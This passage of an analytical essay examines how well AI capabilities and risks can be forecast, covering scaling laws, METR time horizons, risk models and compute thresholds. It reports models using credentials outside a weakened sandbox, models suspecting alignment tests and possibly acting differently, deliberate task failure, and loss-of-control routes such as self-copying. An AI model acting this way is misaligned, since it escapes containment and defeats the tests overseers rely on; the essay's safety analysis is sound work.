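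The choice of test cases may also make the method look more accurate than it is. The main results leave out combinations of models and problems where every model scored zero, on the grounds that such forecasts are trivial. They are trivial only if the largest model's score is already known. A forecaster without that score would want to know how often the formula predicts an ability that fails to appear.

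### Errors larger than the average

A forecast that is usually within 4 points is useful for planning a training run. If one forecast in twenty is badly wrong, the developer loses some money on a disappointing model. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to train has to worry about that one forecast, and the average error doesn't show how large that forecast's error could be.

Van Adrichem and colleagues' forecast for the largest model was better than the standard one in 17 of 19 comparisons using the two kinds of written hint. Even if all 19 forecasts had been independent and none had missed by more than 20 points, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Many of the forecasts concerned the same few models, so they provide less evidence than 19 independent ones would.

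Estimating the rate of large errors would take many more forecasts, and each forecast of a dangerous ability is expensive. A single attempt at the British government's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 for a leading model, according to van Adrichem and colleagues. They suggest that a tester could replay part of a successful attack and let the model finish it, giving weaker models some chance of success. They have not tried this, and it would require an existing successful attack.

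All of these methods also start from an existing test, usually one with known answers. GSM8K, for example, has a worked solution for every problem. A forecast of 26 per cent on GSM8K gives no information about an ability that no test covers, and a model might cause harm through such an ability even if every forecast of its test scores were exactly right.

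## Observations of frontier models

Outsiders cannot train a scaling ladder for frontier models, the most capable commercial models, because the companies that make them rarely publish the recipe. Outsiders can instead test each model when it comes out, plot the result against the release date and extend the line. Two research organisations, METR and Epoch AI, publish the best-known of these trends. A release date is a much less precise input than compute because it stands in for larger training runs, better recipes and the timing of product launches. The trend therefore continues only while companies keep improving their models at the same overall pace.

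### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

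The longest horizon has grown exponentially. When METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the average doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. Recent growth has been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, and *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of machine-learning tasks, gives 4.8 months.

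The horizons are less certain than their growth rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of nearly 38 hours on the WeirdML tasks but about 12 hours on METR's. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

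The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily after that. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating a trend fitted while models were improving within the easier range would predict later progress too early.

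Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast on 14 January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too low because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours, which would require the horizon to double about every three months.

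METR's task set could not show which forecast was better. The estimate of 12 hours had a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of those at least once. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and nearly all of Cotra's original range lies above that. In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

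A prediction about what models can do without writing out their reasoning was more clearly wrong. Most current models work through a problem in text before they answer, which helps anyone monitoring them. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict that the time horizon without such text would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. Because the model solves nearly all of their tasks, they are only confident that the figure is between 8 minutes and an hour. Even at 8 minutes, the model would have passed the 7-minute mark more than a year earlier than predicted.

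### A trend that changed slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record-setting models since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year. Among models without this training, the record had risen by 6 points a year.

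Epoch used data from 1 September 2026 and extended the line to the end of the year, with a range that should contain the next record-setting model 90 per cent of the time. The line gives 165 to 166 for September, with a range of about 162 to 172. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which was not in the data, scored 166. Scores shift by about a point when Epoch updates the index, but the forecast was still very good. The line gives 170 for 31 December, with a range of 166 to 176.

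Extending the previous line from September 2024, at 6 points a year, would have predicted a record of about 145 two years later. That is off by about 20 points, which is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch calculates its range by refitting the line to resampled data and adding the usual scatter of models around it. This method assumes that the line stays straight, so the range does not account for a change in slope, which caused the largest error.

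The slope may be changing again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much Anthropic's own models speed up its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. If models help to build their successors, a line fitted to past models will eventually be too low.

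Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Epoch's public scores do show that Anthropic's best models improved by about 13 points a year before October 2025 and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. But the top score across all companies stayed close to its linear trend, so part of Anthropic's faster improvement may have come from catching up with OpenAI.

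### A fast rise on a single test

Scores on a single test can rise much faster than the index. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Over the same 14 months, the record on the Epoch index rose from about 148 to 166, close to its usual rate.

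Steady progress can produce a rise like this. A score of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19 that the model solves a given problem, and 97.6 per cent means odds of about 41 to 1. If the odds had doubled about every six weeks, the score would have risen from 5 per cent to nearly 60 per cent in the first seven months and to 97.6 per cent in the next seven. A forecaster in July 2025 could not have worked out that rate from the first score alone.

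The speed of the rise shows how little warning a low score gives. A developer that took a Tier 4 score of 5 per cent as evidence that its model was safely far from some mathematical ability would have had about a year's notice. The speed doesn't make the rise a failure of forecasting, because a forecast can turn out wrong only if it gives a date and a number.

The overall index also doesn't show differences between fields. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. At 14 points a year, Astra's 6-point gap is about five months of progress. A forecast that is within a point of the overall index can therefore still be months off for a particular field.

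### What pretraining laws leave out

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which it built from the same pretrained network, in January 2025. The two models therefore have the same pretraining loss, but V3 scores 133 on Epoch's index and R1 scores 140. Under the old trend, a gain of 7 points took about a year.

The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A pretraining scaling law has no term for this training. A rule that counted only pretraining compute would also treat V3 and R1 as equal.

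Developers can also improve a model's results after training by using more compute on each answer. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that do this. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on the index, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day, scores 161.7. Results also depend on the software that lets a model run commands and read their output. METR chooses this software before each evaluation and adjusts it to prevent needless failures, so the time horizon it reports is for the model and software together.

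Pretraining compute still determines much of what later training can achieve. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that developers have reached at each level of compute. They found that larger pretrained models often scored lower than smaller ones before further training, but that the best scores after further training rose much more consistently with compute.

### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

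Reinforcement learning may have its own scaling laws. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one, where a GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip. They described the share of problems that a model solves, R, after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute as

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

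R0 is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half followed it closely. They also found that recipes differ in their ceilings, while many common adjustments change only how quickly a model approaches the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings and would do worse in long ones, so a developer who compared recipes only by their early results could choose the wrong one. The same could happen with the pre-norm and post-norm designs in pretraining.

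This forecasts a task score, which is hard to do with pretraining laws. But it extended the run only twofold, while Marin's Delphi forecast extrapolated 300-fold. The test problems were also of the same kind as the training problems. The curve doesn't predict abilities that the model picks up as a side effect, which are harder to foresee than the ability the developer is training for. The ceiling A is fitted, like the irreducible loss in pretraining, and a new recipe can raise it.

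Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's November tests support this. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

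Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, measures the gap by comparing time horizons at 80 per cent success. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed for its own models on internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. This could matter a great deal, because if a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model could not exceed 80 per cent. Still, METR's research also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

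These results give little reason to be reassured about harm, because breaking into a computer system has a clear test of success, like the tasks on which models have improved fastest.

### How often a model misbehaves

Propensity is how often a model does something it is able to do. To measure one example, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. It then counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

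The propensity fell even though the newer model was better at finding software flaws, a closely related ability. A prediction that misbehaviour would grow with capability would have got the direction wrong. Predicting a further fall in the next model would be no better justified, because developers change propensities, on purpose and by accident, whenever they change the training. Two versions of a model are also far too few to fit a curve.

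Even an accurate rate would depend on the scenarios tested. A figure of 3.1 per cent means that the model misbehaved in about one in 32 of the situations Anthropic had devised, in a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses. Opportunities to misbehave may be much rarer in ordinary use, but a widely used model encounters far more situations than any test contains, including some the testers never imagined.

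### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test. Anthropic said that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

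A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere, and measuring its behaviour in the test more carefully will not reveal the difference. Nuclear physicists did not face this problem, because a uranium nucleus reacts the same way inside and outside a laboratory. Stray neutrons distorted measurements at Los Alamos, but physicists could find and correct that experimental error.

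Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share *a* of scenarios, misbehaves at rate r1 when it does, and at rate r2 when it does not. Then

observed rate = a × r1 + (1 − a) × r2

If *a* is 96 per cent and the observed rate is 3.1 per cent, r2 could be anything from zero to 78 per cent, reaching the maximum if the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. A low observed rate can therefore tell us little about r2 when the model suspects a test in nearly every scenario. The 78 per cent is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 96 and 3.1 per cent figures come from different tests, and a model that considers the possibility of a test does not necessarily believe it or act on it.

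The error could also go the other way, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may treat a break-out as harmless and attempt it more readily than it would on a real system. Nobody knows in general whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested raises or lowers a measured propensity, whereas the physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere knew that most of their simplifications exaggerated the danger.

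Testers can compare cases where a model mentions a test with cases where it does not, but a model may recognise a test without writing about it. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that take a person 15 minutes or more, and recognising an artificial scenario is probably easier than that.

Claude Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in 3.3 per cent of the same sandbox scenarios, almost the same share as Mythos 5.2, though Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. If suspicion alone explained Mythos 5.2's low rate, Opus 5.5 should have had a higher one. This is some evidence that the fall from 39 per cent was partly a real change in behaviour, although unvoiced suspicion could have affected both models.

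High rates are easier to interpret than low ones. When Mythos 5 used outside credentials in 39 per cent of scenarios, Anthropic learned that the model could and sometimes would do so, and that it needed stronger safeguards. Successes in tests of ability are similarly informative. A model may fail a task deliberately, but if it succeeds without cheating, it has at least the ability that the task requires, whether or not it suspected a test.

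## Attempts to calculate or bound the risk from an AI model

Several quantities lie between the compute used to train a model and the harm it might cause. Compute determines the pretraining loss, and the loss partly determines the model's abilities. Harm depends on those abilities and on the model's propensity to do dangerous things, including at a user's request. It also depends on how many people use the model, which systems it can reach, and how much damage each dangerous act does.

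| Quantity | What a forecaster can use |
|---|---|
| Loss | A scaling law, accurate to about 1 per cent within one recipe |
| Ability | Curves fitted to existing tests, often several points off |
| Propensity | Rates measured on one model in chosen scenarios |
| Opportunity | Usage records and guesses about future users |
| Damage | Incident records and expert judgement |

Only a model's loss has a well-tested scaling law. Hints improved van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts of test scores, but forecasting a test score is still far from forecasting harm. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) treat abilities as sources of risk rather than as risks, because harm also depends on who is attacking and how well the targets can defend themselves.

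Expected harm is roughly the number of opportunities for harm, times the chance of harm at each one, times the damage when it happens. Errors in these three figures multiply, and even a perfect forecast of the model's loss would not reduce them. If each figure is ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low. If the tenfold errors are independent, some will usually cancel, and a typical combined error would be about fiftyfold.

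### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act regulates the start of this chain. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must meet extra duties such as adversarial testing and incident reporting. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model used about a quarter of that compute. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Act may also cover models that a company only uses internally, according to Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026).

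Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, so a regulatory threshold based on compute can be applied earlier than any test of the finished model. But the threshold dates from 2023, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers keep getting better results from the same compute.

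Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds are only used to select which models deserve a closer look. This use is reasonable, but it means that a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, tied the timing of tests for dangerous abilities to compute. The company would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts improvements in training methods. For example, a new method that reaches the same loss with half the compute doubles the effective compute. The policy also set a target of a sixfold safety buffer, so that the company would have warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level.

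This assumes that no ability can go from undetectable to dangerous within a sixfold increase. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, Marin's Delphi models scored near the floor on mathematical word problems up to about 10^22 operations, but reached 26 per cent at 10^23. If a dangerous ability grew this fast, most of the buffer could be used up before an ordinary test detected it. More sensitive tests, such as those with hints, could detect it earlier.

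Small errors in the loss also matter, because under the corrected constants for the Chinchilla law, a 1 per cent error in loss at Chinchilla's size is equivalent to about a twofold difference in compute, or half of a fourfold step on a logarithmic scale.

Later versions of the policy rely more on argument. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 3.2, of April 2026, does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. That version calls instead for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Version 3.0 had already dropped cyberattacks as a category.

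### Showing that a model lacks an ability

If a model cannot do something, its propensity and opportunities to do it do not matter. Developers have used this argument for years. Its logic is sound, but it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability.

Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps. Each model in this table could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

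| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The listed success rate for both Opus models is below 5 per cent, but there were too few attempts to establish that. A model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. The upper limit for Opus 4.6, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore 26 per cent, and for Opus 4.5 it is 18 per cent. Establishing a limit of 5 per cent would take 59 attempts, all of them failures. At $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt, that would cost roughly $180,000 to $300,000.

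The last two models completed the same number of steps on average, but one finished the attack three times as often as the other. Each model made only ten attempts, so chance could explain much of the difference. Success also rose with the number of tokens the models could use, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that always fails on one token budget may succeed on a larger one.

Testers can strengthen the argument that a model can't do a dangerous task by giving it every advantage, including extra training, better tools and partial solutions, and by requiring it to fail by a wide margin. But the argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied stricter safeguards as a precaution to models they had not shown to be dangerous, because they could not rule the danger out. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model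 could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic did it for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

Testers can also measure directly how often a model does something harmful. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When testers see no failures, the upper limit on *p* at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which this chance equals 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n*.

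For 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. This is a real bound because it has a stated confidence and assumptions, but it is weak for a product that people use very often. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about a million failures. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

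The trials also have to be independent. If a tester uses 100 prompts and runs each 30 times, the 3,000 results come from only 100 situations. The limit on the share of situations in which the model reliably fails is then about 3 per cent.

The most demanding assumption is that real use resembles the test. Suppose 1 per cent of real use is of a kind the test left out. The trials set no limit on the failure rate in that part, so in the worst case the model fails every time. The limit for all use is then 1 per cent plus nearly 0.1 per cent, or about 11 times the original figure. More trials of the same kind would hardly lower it. Attackers look for situations that testers left out, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them.

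### Forecasting responses too rare to observe

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether a single answer was harmful. This gives more information per trial, because language models choose their words partly at random, and a prompt that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one the next time. The paper then examines how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

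Engineers use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate extremes such as the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. Jones and colleagues use it to derive a scaling law in which −log(p) falls as a power of the number of prompts, where p is the highest probability found. They fit the law to the ten highest values in the test.

In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. The law then predicts a chance of about one in 15,000 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in 3,000 for the worst of 100,000. A developer can therefore estimate how the risk grows with the number of prompts before any harmful answer has appeared.

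They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. In the main test on dangerous information, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

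This forecast is the closest thing to a scaling law for risk, but it is too low a third of the time, so it can't serve as an upper limit. The experiments extended to at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, while a popular model may receive billions a day. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. They suggest sampling real traffic and updating the forecast while the model is in use, which would help with gradual changes but could still miss a new kind of attack.

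Newer methods need fewer samples to measure rare behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making a deliberately unsafe version of a model, sampling harmful answers from it, and correcting for how much less likely the original model was to give them. With 500 samples, the method can measure a probability of about one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have a 5 per cent chance of finding even one such answer in 500 tries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training a model so that forecasts of its worst behaviour become more accurate.

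Estimates from both methods still depend on the choice of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates of how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with both the set of prompts and the model.

### Estimating the damage from cyberattacks

Some companies define unacceptable outcomes by how much harm they cause. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI counts a malicious use as catastrophic if it causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. To apply such a definition, a company has to estimate how much harm a model could cause as well as what the model can do.

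Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The team, led by the non-profit SaferAI, uses the formula

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In one method, analysts first estimate each factor in the risk of a cyberattack without AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. They break the chance of success into the chances of completing each step of the attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Experts then estimate how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular problem from a standard test. The link between test scores and harm therefore depends on expert judgement.

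The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each of the nine had to make 50 estimates for that scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled expected damage was higher with late-2025 AI than without AI. In the other two, it was lower, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which left out the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average.

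On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Three of the four factors in the formula are quantities, and if all three were 70 per cent too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

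Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. Nearly three quarters of the added cost would come from simple attacks such as phishing. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public access gives them.

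The authors assumed most of these numbers other than the starting estimate, and they present the result as an illustration. They make a strong claim only about public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion even if the starting estimate is at the bottom of its range. Varying the starting estimate does not test the assumptions about AI's effect, because they stay the same across the range.

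*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) raises the objection that attackers can make such risk models obsolete by changing their methods. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, add that a risk model covering only some of the possible attacks gives an estimate closer to a lower bound on risk than an upper bound.

They also criticise the common assumption that the uncertain numbers in a risk model are independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the next AI model has a one-in-ten chance of being good enough for each. The chance that it can do all five is one in 100,000 if the steps are independent, but one in ten if they all depend on the same skill. Abilities tend to improve together, so the second figure may be nearer the truth.

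Murray and colleagues respond to doubts about their risk estimates by arguing that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of total risk and still rank the same safeguard as most helpful. These are good reasons to use risk models to choose between safeguards. But using a risk model to declare a system safe would require checking the model against outcomes, and there are no catastrophic outcomes to check it against.

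### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a stricter guarantee. It needs a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI affects, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof, checkable by computer, that the AI's actions will lead only to those outcomes in the modelled world.

For an AI that controls the heating of a chemical tank, the world model would contain equations for temperature and pressure, and the acceptable outcomes might be all those in which the pressure stays below 10 bar. Unlike the 3,000 trials, a proof would cover every situation the equations allow, including those no one has tested.

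But the proof applies to the equations, which may leave out a corroded valve in the real tank. Under the proposal, a world model can allow for such uncertainty. If the model assumes that the valve may be anywhere between new and badly corroded, a proof for the whole range will hold for the real valve. This works for valves because engineers know how they fail. For a chatbot that advises millions of people, the world model would need to include how those people respond, and it is hard even to state which responses count as harm.

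### Comparing AI with the ignition calculation

The 1946 ignition calculation worked as a bound because it had an inequality that ruled out ignition, a physical upper limit on the unknown input, simplifications that erred in a known direction, and measurements of related reactions for comparison.

Some inequalities of this kind also apply to AI. If an attack needs several steps, its chance of success cannot be higher than the chance of completing the hardest one, whether or not the steps are independent. Another inequality, which closely resembles the energy balance in hot air, applies to a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The program will die out if each copy makes, on average, less than one new copy before someone removes it. The physicists could show that energy loss exceeded energy gain at every temperature, but nobody can show that this average will stay below one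 for a program that may find new ways to spread.

Computing hardware physically limits how much work an AI can do. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a data centre that performs 10^20 operations a second could produce at most 500 million tokens a second with a model of 100 billion active parameters. Real data centres fall short of their maximum, so this calculation overestimates their output, which is the safer error. However, the ceiling limits only the amount of text, and a dozen tokens can be enough to give away a password. The ceiling also rises whenever developers make a smaller model with the same abilities, whereas the 2-barn ceiling on the nitrogen cross-section came from the size of the nucleus, which is fixed.

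The simplifications in AI risk estimates do not all err on the same side:

| Simplification | Likely effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Attackers get past every safeguard | Too high |
| Defenders gain nothing from AI | Too high |
| Only the listed kinds of attack occur | Too low |
| The model's abilities are independent | Usually too low |
| AI adds only a fraction to today's number of attacks | Too low if AI can attack without human help |
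| The model did its best in the tests | Too low |

Anterola and colleagues call their figure an upper bound because they ignored AI's benefits to defenders, but they also say they may have underestimated the number of attacks, so the total could be too high or too low. This makes their calculation more like Oppenheimer's estimate of the critical mass than like the ignition calculation. An analyst could choose the pessimistic option every time, but the total would then have no limit, because there is no ceiling on the number of attacks or the damage from each.

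Records of cybercrime are poor. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, a thirtieth of the estimated worldwide cost. Jackson and colleagues warn that as AI becomes part of ordinary attacks, it will get harder to compare attacks with and without AI, because few without it will remain as a baseline. They find no historical analogues for a loss of control over AI. Tests on weaker models are the nearest substitute, but a weaker model's failure to escape from a sandbox is poor evidence about a stronger one.

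### A harm with a bottleneck

These ingredients are easiest to find for a narrow harm that is capped by something the AI cannot change. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills from an account that holds $10,000 and has no overdraft. As long as the bank's software enforces that limit, the agent can lose at most $10,000 from the account, however capable or malicious it is. Like the five-hour limit on the drive to the airport, this bound does not require predicting behaviour. It fails if the agent can break into the bank's software, and it covers only payments from that account.

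Physical barriers can play the same role in much more serious harms. Anterola and colleagues note that some stages of making a biological weapon are limited by materials and hands-on skill rather than information. Even extensive help with information may raise the overall chance of success very little while those stages remain difficult. If one necessary stage succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, at most one attempt in 1,000 can succeed overall, even if AI makes every other stage certain to succeed.

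Unlike a risk model, this argument does not require an estimate of the AI's ability at the other stages. Researchers could set the ceiling by measuring how often volunteers succeed at a harmless equivalent of the difficult stage, with and without AI. This would be a safe measurement of one component, like the one made for nitrogen with the Oak Ridge accelerator.

The ceiling could be higher if there are several ways through the difficult stage. With three separate ways, each with a chance of one in 1,000, someone who can try them all has a chance of about three in 1,000. Automated laboratories could also raise the ceiling, because they may let an AI supply the hands-on skill. The ceiling applies to each attempt, so a limit on the yearly risk also needs a limit on how many people try. Anterola and colleagues judge the present evidence too thin to support a number, though researchers know how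 to define the missing quantities.

### Loss of control

A loss of control would mean that an AI system pursues its own course and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. There is no known step that every route to this outcome must pass through. An AI might copy itself to other computers, persuade someone to help it, or gradually take over decisions that people stop checking. Blocking one route leaves the others open, and nobody has a complete list of them.

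The barriers also depend on the AI's ability. Nitrogen nuclei could not change the energy balance, but a capable model can search for flaws in the software that contains it. Assuming that a safeguard will hold therefore means assuming a limit on the model's ability, which is the quantity in doubt. Tests of how a model tends to behave cannot make up for this uncertainty while the model may recognise that it is being tested, because the direction of the resulting error is unknown.

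Physical isolation is the best way to bound the risk from an AI model. A model on a computer with no network connection cannot copy itself over the internet, and this limit comes from physics rather than the model's good behaviour. But people still read its answers and act on them, and companies build these models for wide use. A bound for an isolated model would not apply to one that writes software and sends emails for millions of customers.

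In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a very powerful AI. He named it after Arthur Compton, who is associated with the three-in-a-million threshold.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of how likely various AI risks are to cause catastrophic harm. These estimates are informed opinions rather than calculations, but they are useful when nothing better exists. A company that published a Compton constant today would have to rely on much the same kind of judgement, because it would have no inequality or ceiling from which to derive the number.
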